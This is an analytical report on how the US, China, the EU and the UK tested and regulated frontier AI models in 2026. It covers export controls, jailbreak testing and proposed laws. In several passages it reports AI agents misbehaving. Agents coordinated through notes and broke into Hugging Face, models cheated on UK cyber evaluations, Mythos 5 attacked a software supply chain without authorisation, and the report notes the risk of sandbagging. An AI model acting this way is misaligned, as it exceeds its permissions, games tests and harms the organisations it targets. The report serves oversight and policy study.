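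An agency that tests American models and also defends them abroad could have conflicting duties, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it promoted the reactors it licensed. The conflict is milder at CAISI because it does not grant licences.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That number suggests testing had become routine, but it doesn't show what the tests found or whether any company changed a model because of them.

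### What the evaluators receive

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful answers. Because these safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, developers often give CAISI versions with them reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which helps if evaluators need to compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

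These tests measure how much harm a model could do without safeguards. The risk to the public also depends on how easily users can get around the safeguards, so evaluators need to test the finished product as well. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model and would get the same test results with their safeguards removed. But Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

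A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one forbidden behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak.

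Outsiders have had little chance to judge the quality of such tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Models like this can find flaws that people have overlooked for years in important software, which makes them useful to attackers as well as defenders.

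For nearly two weeks, Trump delayed signing an executive order on early government access to new AI models because he worried it would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Earlier drafts had set the access period at 90 days. In the order he signed on 2 June, he asked for no more than 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

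Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defence of computer systems, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring how capable a model is in cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

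Officials also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

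The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then its partners another 14, officials would have had the model for 44 days when the public got it.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as authority for a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing, and another part of the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

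Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order requires the agency to assess models even if their developers do not cooperate. But the order does not compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. If a company refused, the NSA would presumably have to wait until the model was on sale.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI tests for biological dangers, but the order never mentions CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service noted that further gaps could arise if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details of models in federal computer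 systems could attract attackers.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

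The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one this broadly.

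Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

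Both grounds were open to challenge. An earlier export rule had covered a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that are needed to run a copy, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may have lacked that power. A regulation about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also a weak basis for shutting out users from every foreign country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

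The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

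If Anthropic's tests were sound, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. But CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Officials had reason to worry on 12 June. The model had been out for three days, and Anthropic itself considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could not rule out that one way around Fable's safeguards would lead to a worse one. A short suspension during further tests, like grounding an aircraft, would have been easier to defend if the government had explained what it feared and what Anthropic had to fix.

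Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after a review of their "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable was available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

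When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. It had worked with officials on testing for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway. But it made the promises just after a shutdown that officials could have repeated, so it is hard to tell how voluntary they were.

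The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed system scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. The NSA's benchmark would not have settled the dispute, because it measures what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks.

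### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June OpenAI introduced three GPT-5.6 models, the most powerful being Sol. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked it to give access first to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told officials who they were. It planned a general release within weeks.

The request followed concerns from the White House offices for cybersecurity and science, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance. In practice, OpenAI sent names to officials,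 who gave feedback.

Based on its own tests, OpenAI had not put Sol in its highest category of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

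CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and that night OpenAI announced it would release the models on 9 July. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

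### A framework for a few companies

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August White House staff explained it to a group of companies but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor pointed out that companies without an invitation might have to decide whether to take part in a process whose rules they had not seen.

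Nolan (2026) reported leaked details of the framework in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. A group of officials from different parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, reviews each model.

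Companies should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. Testing this late makes the results more relevant, since an early version can behave differently from the finished product, but it leaves less time to fix a serious fault. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on which of the company's employees can use it.

That restriction is useful because models can do damage before release, while they are still inside a company. OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents involved in testing an unreleased model in early May. The agents, AI programs that can carry out tasks on their own, had begun leaving each other notes about their assigned security tasks and eventually shared partial methods of attack. A review that starts when a model is nearly ready to launch would come too late to prevent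 this kind of accident.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but it also excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most and a kind of release that nobody can reverse. The government could make Anthropic switch Fable off because the model ran on computers the company controlled, but it could not recall copies of an open-weight model that users had already downloaded.

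CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret. Neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its new Astra model, and called the process "productive".

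### Whether companies really need permission

Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning companies wait for the government's consent even though the law doesn't require a licence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had been running an informal licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" that repurposes existing laws.

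The government's denial is legally accurate in OpenAI's case. Nobody has reported a binding order, and OpenAI described its choice as voluntary. But Techopedia cites a report that Lutnick called Altman and warned against releasing GPT-5.6 publicly without approval. Lutnick had shut down the two best models of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, just two weeks earlier, and a company would find it hard to refuse such a request from him.

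The word "licensing" is literally correct in Anthropic's case, because for 18 days the Commerce Department required a licence to give foreigners access to Fable. Lutnick ended the requirement by announcing that "A license is no longer required". A week later, the White House official claimed that companies need no permission.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advice from another law firm, suggested that developers consider adding up to 30 days to their release schedules for a review. This would be sensible whether the review was voluntary or compulsory, so it doesn't show which it was in practice. The real test would be whether a company could release a powerful model over officials' objections without penalty, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried this in June.

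The strongest argument for the government's actions is that cyberattacks can do lasting damage before anyone can respond. Suppose a hospital's software has a flaw that a new model can find within an hour. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the hospital has to fix the flaw before an attacker uses it. If the hospital or its software vendor gets the model 30 days earlier, they may finish the repair in time. A delay of two or three weeks could be worthwhile even if it prevented only one serious attack.

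But delaying a release helps only the defenders who get early access, and every other hospital has to wait. The benefit also lasts only until another developer offers a similar model, which could happen quickly if Chinese open-weight models are close behind. The case is therefore stronger for briefly delaying an unusually capable model than for delaying releases routinely.

Critics of the system disagree about what should replace it. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, who called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more burdensome than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of several bills in Congress, wanted a civilian agency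 in charge instead of the national security agencies. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that Senate Democrats also complained of unpredictable policy. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and transparent process set out in law.

### Secrecy, appeals and favouritism

There are good reasons to keep parts of the testing secret. Attackers could learn from published test questions which techniques work, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them to avoid being covered. These reasons don't justify hiding the whole framework. The government could publish the threshold in general terms, the name of the deciding official, the deadline and the grounds for asking a company to wait. It did much the same with its export controls on encryption. The Next Web describes the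 hidden thresholds and classified benchmarks as a barrier that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

Without published criteria, a company cannot know what it must do to pass a review, and it cannot show that officials have treated it differently from a competitor. Officials also find it harder to resist a powerful company that asks for faster clearance, because they have no rule to point to.

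Critics also object that there is no way to appeal. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights enforceable in court. A formal order, such as the one to Anthropic, at least gives a company or its customers something to challenge, as the lawsuit over Fable shows. A request is harder to contest, because the government can reply that it never required anything. In this respect, informal pressure protects companies less than a licensing law would. An applicant for a nuclear licence, for example, knows what to submit and who will decide.

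The lack of rules makes favouritism easier, though no public evidence shows that favouritism determined either decision in June. During the GPT-5.6 preview, officials influenced which businesses could use a leading model before their competitors. In August, larger AI companies learned what the framework contained, while smaller ones did not. Some open-weight developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

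The government also treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. One innocent explanation is that Fable was already on the market, whereas officials could ask OpenAI to wait before launching. But the War Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. The Commerce Department could have addressed this speculation by publishing its concerns and explaining whether they applied to other models.

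### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI at the White House, and they signed a one-page set of voluntary standards. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits" to check that their models act as intended. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists these as internal controls on the models' capabilities, internal teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The June order's benchmark measures how useful a model would be for hacking. The accord's controls are also meant to catch a model that does something its developer never intended, a danger the order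 largely left out.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It had 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating it, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models. Clayton said the group had also agreed on a way to make sure companies carried out the accord.

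On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, the companies would announce a process for monitoring whether their models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

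The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are ready. Each company also hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that led to false pollution reports about factories in Gujarat. An AI company has more reason than those factories to want an honest audit, since a model that escapes its control can harm the company too. But none of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or delay a model because of them.

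If the task force's 120 days began with Trump's announcement, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the deadline for the board committees to meet. So the task force would have to write most of its recommendations before it could see whether the accord was working.

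## China, the European Union and the United Kingdom: three other state roles in AI

When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026, China had been checking chatbots before launch for almost three years. China's system covers hundreds of ordinary products as well as the most capable models, and officials use it mainly to control the content they produce.

### Who has to file in China

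China regulates generative AI through the *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), better known as the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, issued them with six other agencies. They apply to anyone who offers the Chinese public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Such a service must uphold "socialist core values" and must not, for example, incite people to overthrow the state or damage the country's image. Companies and research institutes that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so the measures do not cover internal deployment.

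A service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, describes two routes. A company makes a full filing for a model that it built, fine-tuned or runs itself. If its app only calls a model that has already been filed, the company needs just a lighter registration, which local offices handle.

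### What the company tests and what officials test

The company first assesses its own model. The technical rules come from the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, which a national standards committee issued in February 2024. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, these rules cover training data, the model itself and security measures, among other subjects. A national standard with similar tests took effect in November 2025.

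Under the 2024 requirements, the company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese history or politics.

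Officials then try the model themselves. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise, describes the process based on interviews in spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. A company hands over its self-assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords, and creates test accounts for the provincial internet authority. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes several times.

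The lawyers disagreed about who does this testing. Some said that provincial offices test the models, others said that these offices just forward the documents to Beijing, and some had heard that the CAC used outside agencies. The CAC has not published what the official tests contain, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected them to focus on content. ToolNavs, an unofficial directory of AI tools, puts the whole process at three to six months.

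Scholars have disagreed about whether this registration is a licence. China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after launch, and the Interim Measures refer to the same procedure. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local officials. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote that regulators treated registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model.

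Bit Wise's evidence favours Sheehan, since officials get access before launch and can keep a service offline. In *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*, the state-run newspaper Global Times also described filing as a condition of public launch. The filing requirement is therefore approval regulation in practice. As with the American reviews of 2026, officials have more control over a launch than the wording of the rules suggests.

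### Forbidden content and dangerous capabilities

A model could pass all these tests and still be dangerous, because the question banks measure whether a finished chatbot gives forbidden answers, not what the model could do without its safeguards. For example, a chatbot that reliably refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests might be very good at breaking into a company's network.

The 2024 requirements urge companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological weapons. But they set no test questions or pass rates for these dangers.

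China widened its AI rules in 2025, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year. In October it added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that calls for risk monitoring and assessment as well as support for the technology. Since September, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. New guidance on emergencies sorts incidents into four levels of severity and lists large data leaks and grave violations of socialist core values among the serious ones.

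The change closest to a check on dangerous capabilities was an August 2025 draft on research ethics. It would require outside experts to review certain projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems. The review could start while a model was still in development, a stage at which the filing system does not require one.

### What the filing system has achieved

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that the total was 1,245 by the end of October 2026, and that another 955 applications had completed the lighter registration. One company can file several services, so these are not counts of models or developers.

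The system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching products, but it may delay them. The CAC publishes no list of failed or abandoned applications from which to calculate a rejection rate. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might sell to businesses instead, or launch abroad while they waited. Apple registered its AI features for Chinese users in July 2026, nearly two years after launching them in the United States. Apple also needed a Chinese partner, and chose Alibaba's Qwen models, so the filing system was not the only possible cause of the delay.

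The volume of filings limits how closely officials can review each one. The CAC added 133 services in September and October 2026, or about two a day. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering saving thorough reviews for riskier models.

There is even less evidence on safety. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against misuse of AI, which included a search for unfiled models. By June, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 illegal or prohibited items and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline. These figures show that officials enforce the rules, but not whether users were any safer, and they don't cover cyberattacks or weapons.

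### The European Union: duties without prior approval

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with dangerous capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models, because these may pose "systemic risk". Any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose this risk.

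A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it knows it is developing such a model. The company must then evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

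Most of the leading companies have promised to meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

None of this requires prior approval. An AI company that has done its own assessment may release the model without waiting for EU regulators to agree, whereas a drug company has to wait while the FDA judges its trials.

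### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. Their duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice for resolving doubts. If talking fails, it can go further in several steps:

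1. It can demand documents and other information. A company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers risks a fine.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it may do this when the information it received is insufficient, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the source code as well as the ordinary interface.
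3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into line.

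An amending law, the AI Omnibus, left these powers and their starting date unchanged. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

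### The first four months of enforcement

Within weeks, the AI Office used the first of its new powers, requesting information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

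The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. As of early December 2026, the office is not known to have taken any formal step beyond requesting information. It has not yet used its power to evaluate a model or order one off the market.

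The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* describes a dispute, also exposed by these incidents, over how early the law applies. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research and testing. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the European market. If the members are right, the AI Office has little power over models still inside a company, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face.

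European authorities have also had difficulty getting access to the models. They had almost no view of the early Mythos model that selected companies received in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), negotiations and the American export controls then delayed access until September, and ENISA still did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

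Most of that delay came before the AI Office could demand access, so its new powers might help next time. But if the US government forbids a company to share a model abroad and the EU demands access to it, the company can't obey both. The EU's strongest threat is to ban a model from its market, which matters little if the company isn't selling the model there.

The office employed around 125 people by autumn 2026, including lawyers and policy staff, so fewer than that can test a frontier model. The Commission had announced 38 additional staff in July and has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. It is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Benifei and other critics consider the staffing far too low. An EU official admitted to AFP that Brussels might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe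 depends on their technology.

### The United Kingdom: a state laboratory without a veto

Britain has the technical staff that the EU's AI Office lacks, but none of the Office's legal powers. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has tested frontier models since November 2023. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a budget of £66 million a year. The American equivalent, CAISI, gets about $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

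Companies give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before release. It had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, and its testers got past the safeguards on all of them, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). It can report a danger to the company, to ministers and usually to the public, but it cannot delay a release.

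The institute's findings have nevertheless changed products. Between May and August 2025, it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against people getting help with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of those safeguards, models with some protections removed and a view of its internal monitoring. The institute submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses that led to fixes, such as engineering changes and better-trained classifiers, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, which summarises OpenAI's account.

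This is good evidence that a state evaluator can be useful without compulsory powers, at least when a fix is cheap and the company wants it. It doesn't show what happens when a fix is expensive. OpenAI chose which examples to publish, and outsiders don't know whether it rejected other advice. In September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models, but the institute had no power to require a change.

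The institute's reports also show why a clean test result is weak evidence that a model is safe. In July 2026 it found that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It also found that the usual limits on an agent's computing power during a test affect how capable the agent appears. Evaluators who set the limit too low could pass a model that a well-funded attacker would find far more useful than the test suggested.

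### When the tester loses control or access

In 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, tried to attack a software supply chain. Eastern Eye reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute admitted that it should not have given the agents unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It halted some tests, suspended work with Mythos, and reported the incident to Britain's cybersecurity and data protection authorities.

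The institute also published an account of what went wrong, which is to its credit. But a government laboratory that removes a model's safeguards needs containment as strong as a company's and someone outside the laboratory to check it.

A company or its home government can also withdraw consent to testing. In September 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had secured access to the latest models and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

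NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked how long this would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law could require companies to share models they sell in Britain, but Washington could still forbid them to do so.

Britain had no dedicated AI law by late 2026. In August Narayan said the government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In October he promised to amend a cybersecurity bill already in preparation to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that serious cases are reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* notes that many details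 were unsettled. None of the measures he announced would let the institute block a release.

### How the three compare

| | Who tests | When | Access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The company, then internet officials or agencies they use | Before public launch | Test accounts and the company's documents | Yes: officials can withhold acceptance of the filing |
| European Union | The company; the AI Office may test too | The company before release; the AI Office if information is insufficient or experts raise an alarm | By law, up to the source code | No prior approval, but the AI Office can order a withdrawal |
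| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, as well as the company | Before and after release | Whatever the company agrees to, sometimes with safeguards removed | None |

China has the most control over whether a model is launched, but its published tests would not detect the dangers that most worry the EU and the UK. The UK has the most experience of looking for those dangers. The EU has a legal right of access to models and the power to remove them, though nobody yet knows how well its office would use these powers.

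All three systems are weakest before a company offers a model to the public. China's measures exempt internal use, it is disputed whether the EU's rules apply at that stage, and Britain can examine only what companies choose to share. No regulator can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, but any government can run its own tests on it. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that its cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading American models.

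## Proposals for a permanent legal regime, from required testing to state-run development

In early December 2026, no US federal law required anyone outside a frontier AI company to test its models before release. Officials had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer with an export-control letter and a request. Members of Congress and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have proposed more permanent arrangements. The table lists the main proposals, starting with the one that gives the state the least power. The thresholds are the number of calculations used to train a model.

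| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers it | Who can block | Appeal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Training above 10^26 | Nobody, once the developer has taken part | No veto to appeal against | In a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Private assessors with a government licence | Training above 10^26, by a company with very high spending and revenue | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Hearing, then federal courts | In House committees |
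| Amodei's two essays | A public agency or authorised private assessors | A computing threshold | Government | Safeguards promised but not specified | No bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Training above 10^25 | The department, even before training | Presumably the ordinary courts | In committees of both chambers |
| State-run project | The project itself | Work at the frontier | Government, as operator | None specified | No bill |

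The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### Compulsory tests without a veto

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits. A company can release several models between audits, so the audits are mainly a check on how the company works and come too late for deciding whether a particular model should go on sale.

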